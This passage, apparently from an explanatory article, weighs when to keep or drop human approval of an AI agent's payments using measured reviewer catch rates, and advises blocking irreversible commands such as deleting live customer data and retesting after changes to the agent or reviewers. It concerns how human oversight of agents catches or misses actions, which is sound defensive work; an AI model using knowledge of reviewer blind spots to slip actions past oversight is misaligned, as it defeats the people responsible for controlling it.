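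Removing the human step makes sense for a group of payments if even the top of the interval is below the minimum and redesign hasn't helped. At 80% recovery, the clerks in this example would meet that condition. Narrowing the queue may be enough, however. If all eight errors occur among 200 payments that need a judgement about the contract, reviewing only those costs about $440 a month, including false refusals, and the minimum falls back to 14%. The other 800 would still go through the fixed rules, and an auditor could check a sample of them afterwards.

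This calculation doesn't suit actions that nobody can undo. If reviewers miss most commands that would delete live customer data, the company should block or delay those commands rather than let them run without review.

Even after a good result, the company should repeat the test when it changes the agent's model, the approval screen or the reviewers, because the old catch rate was measured under different conditions.
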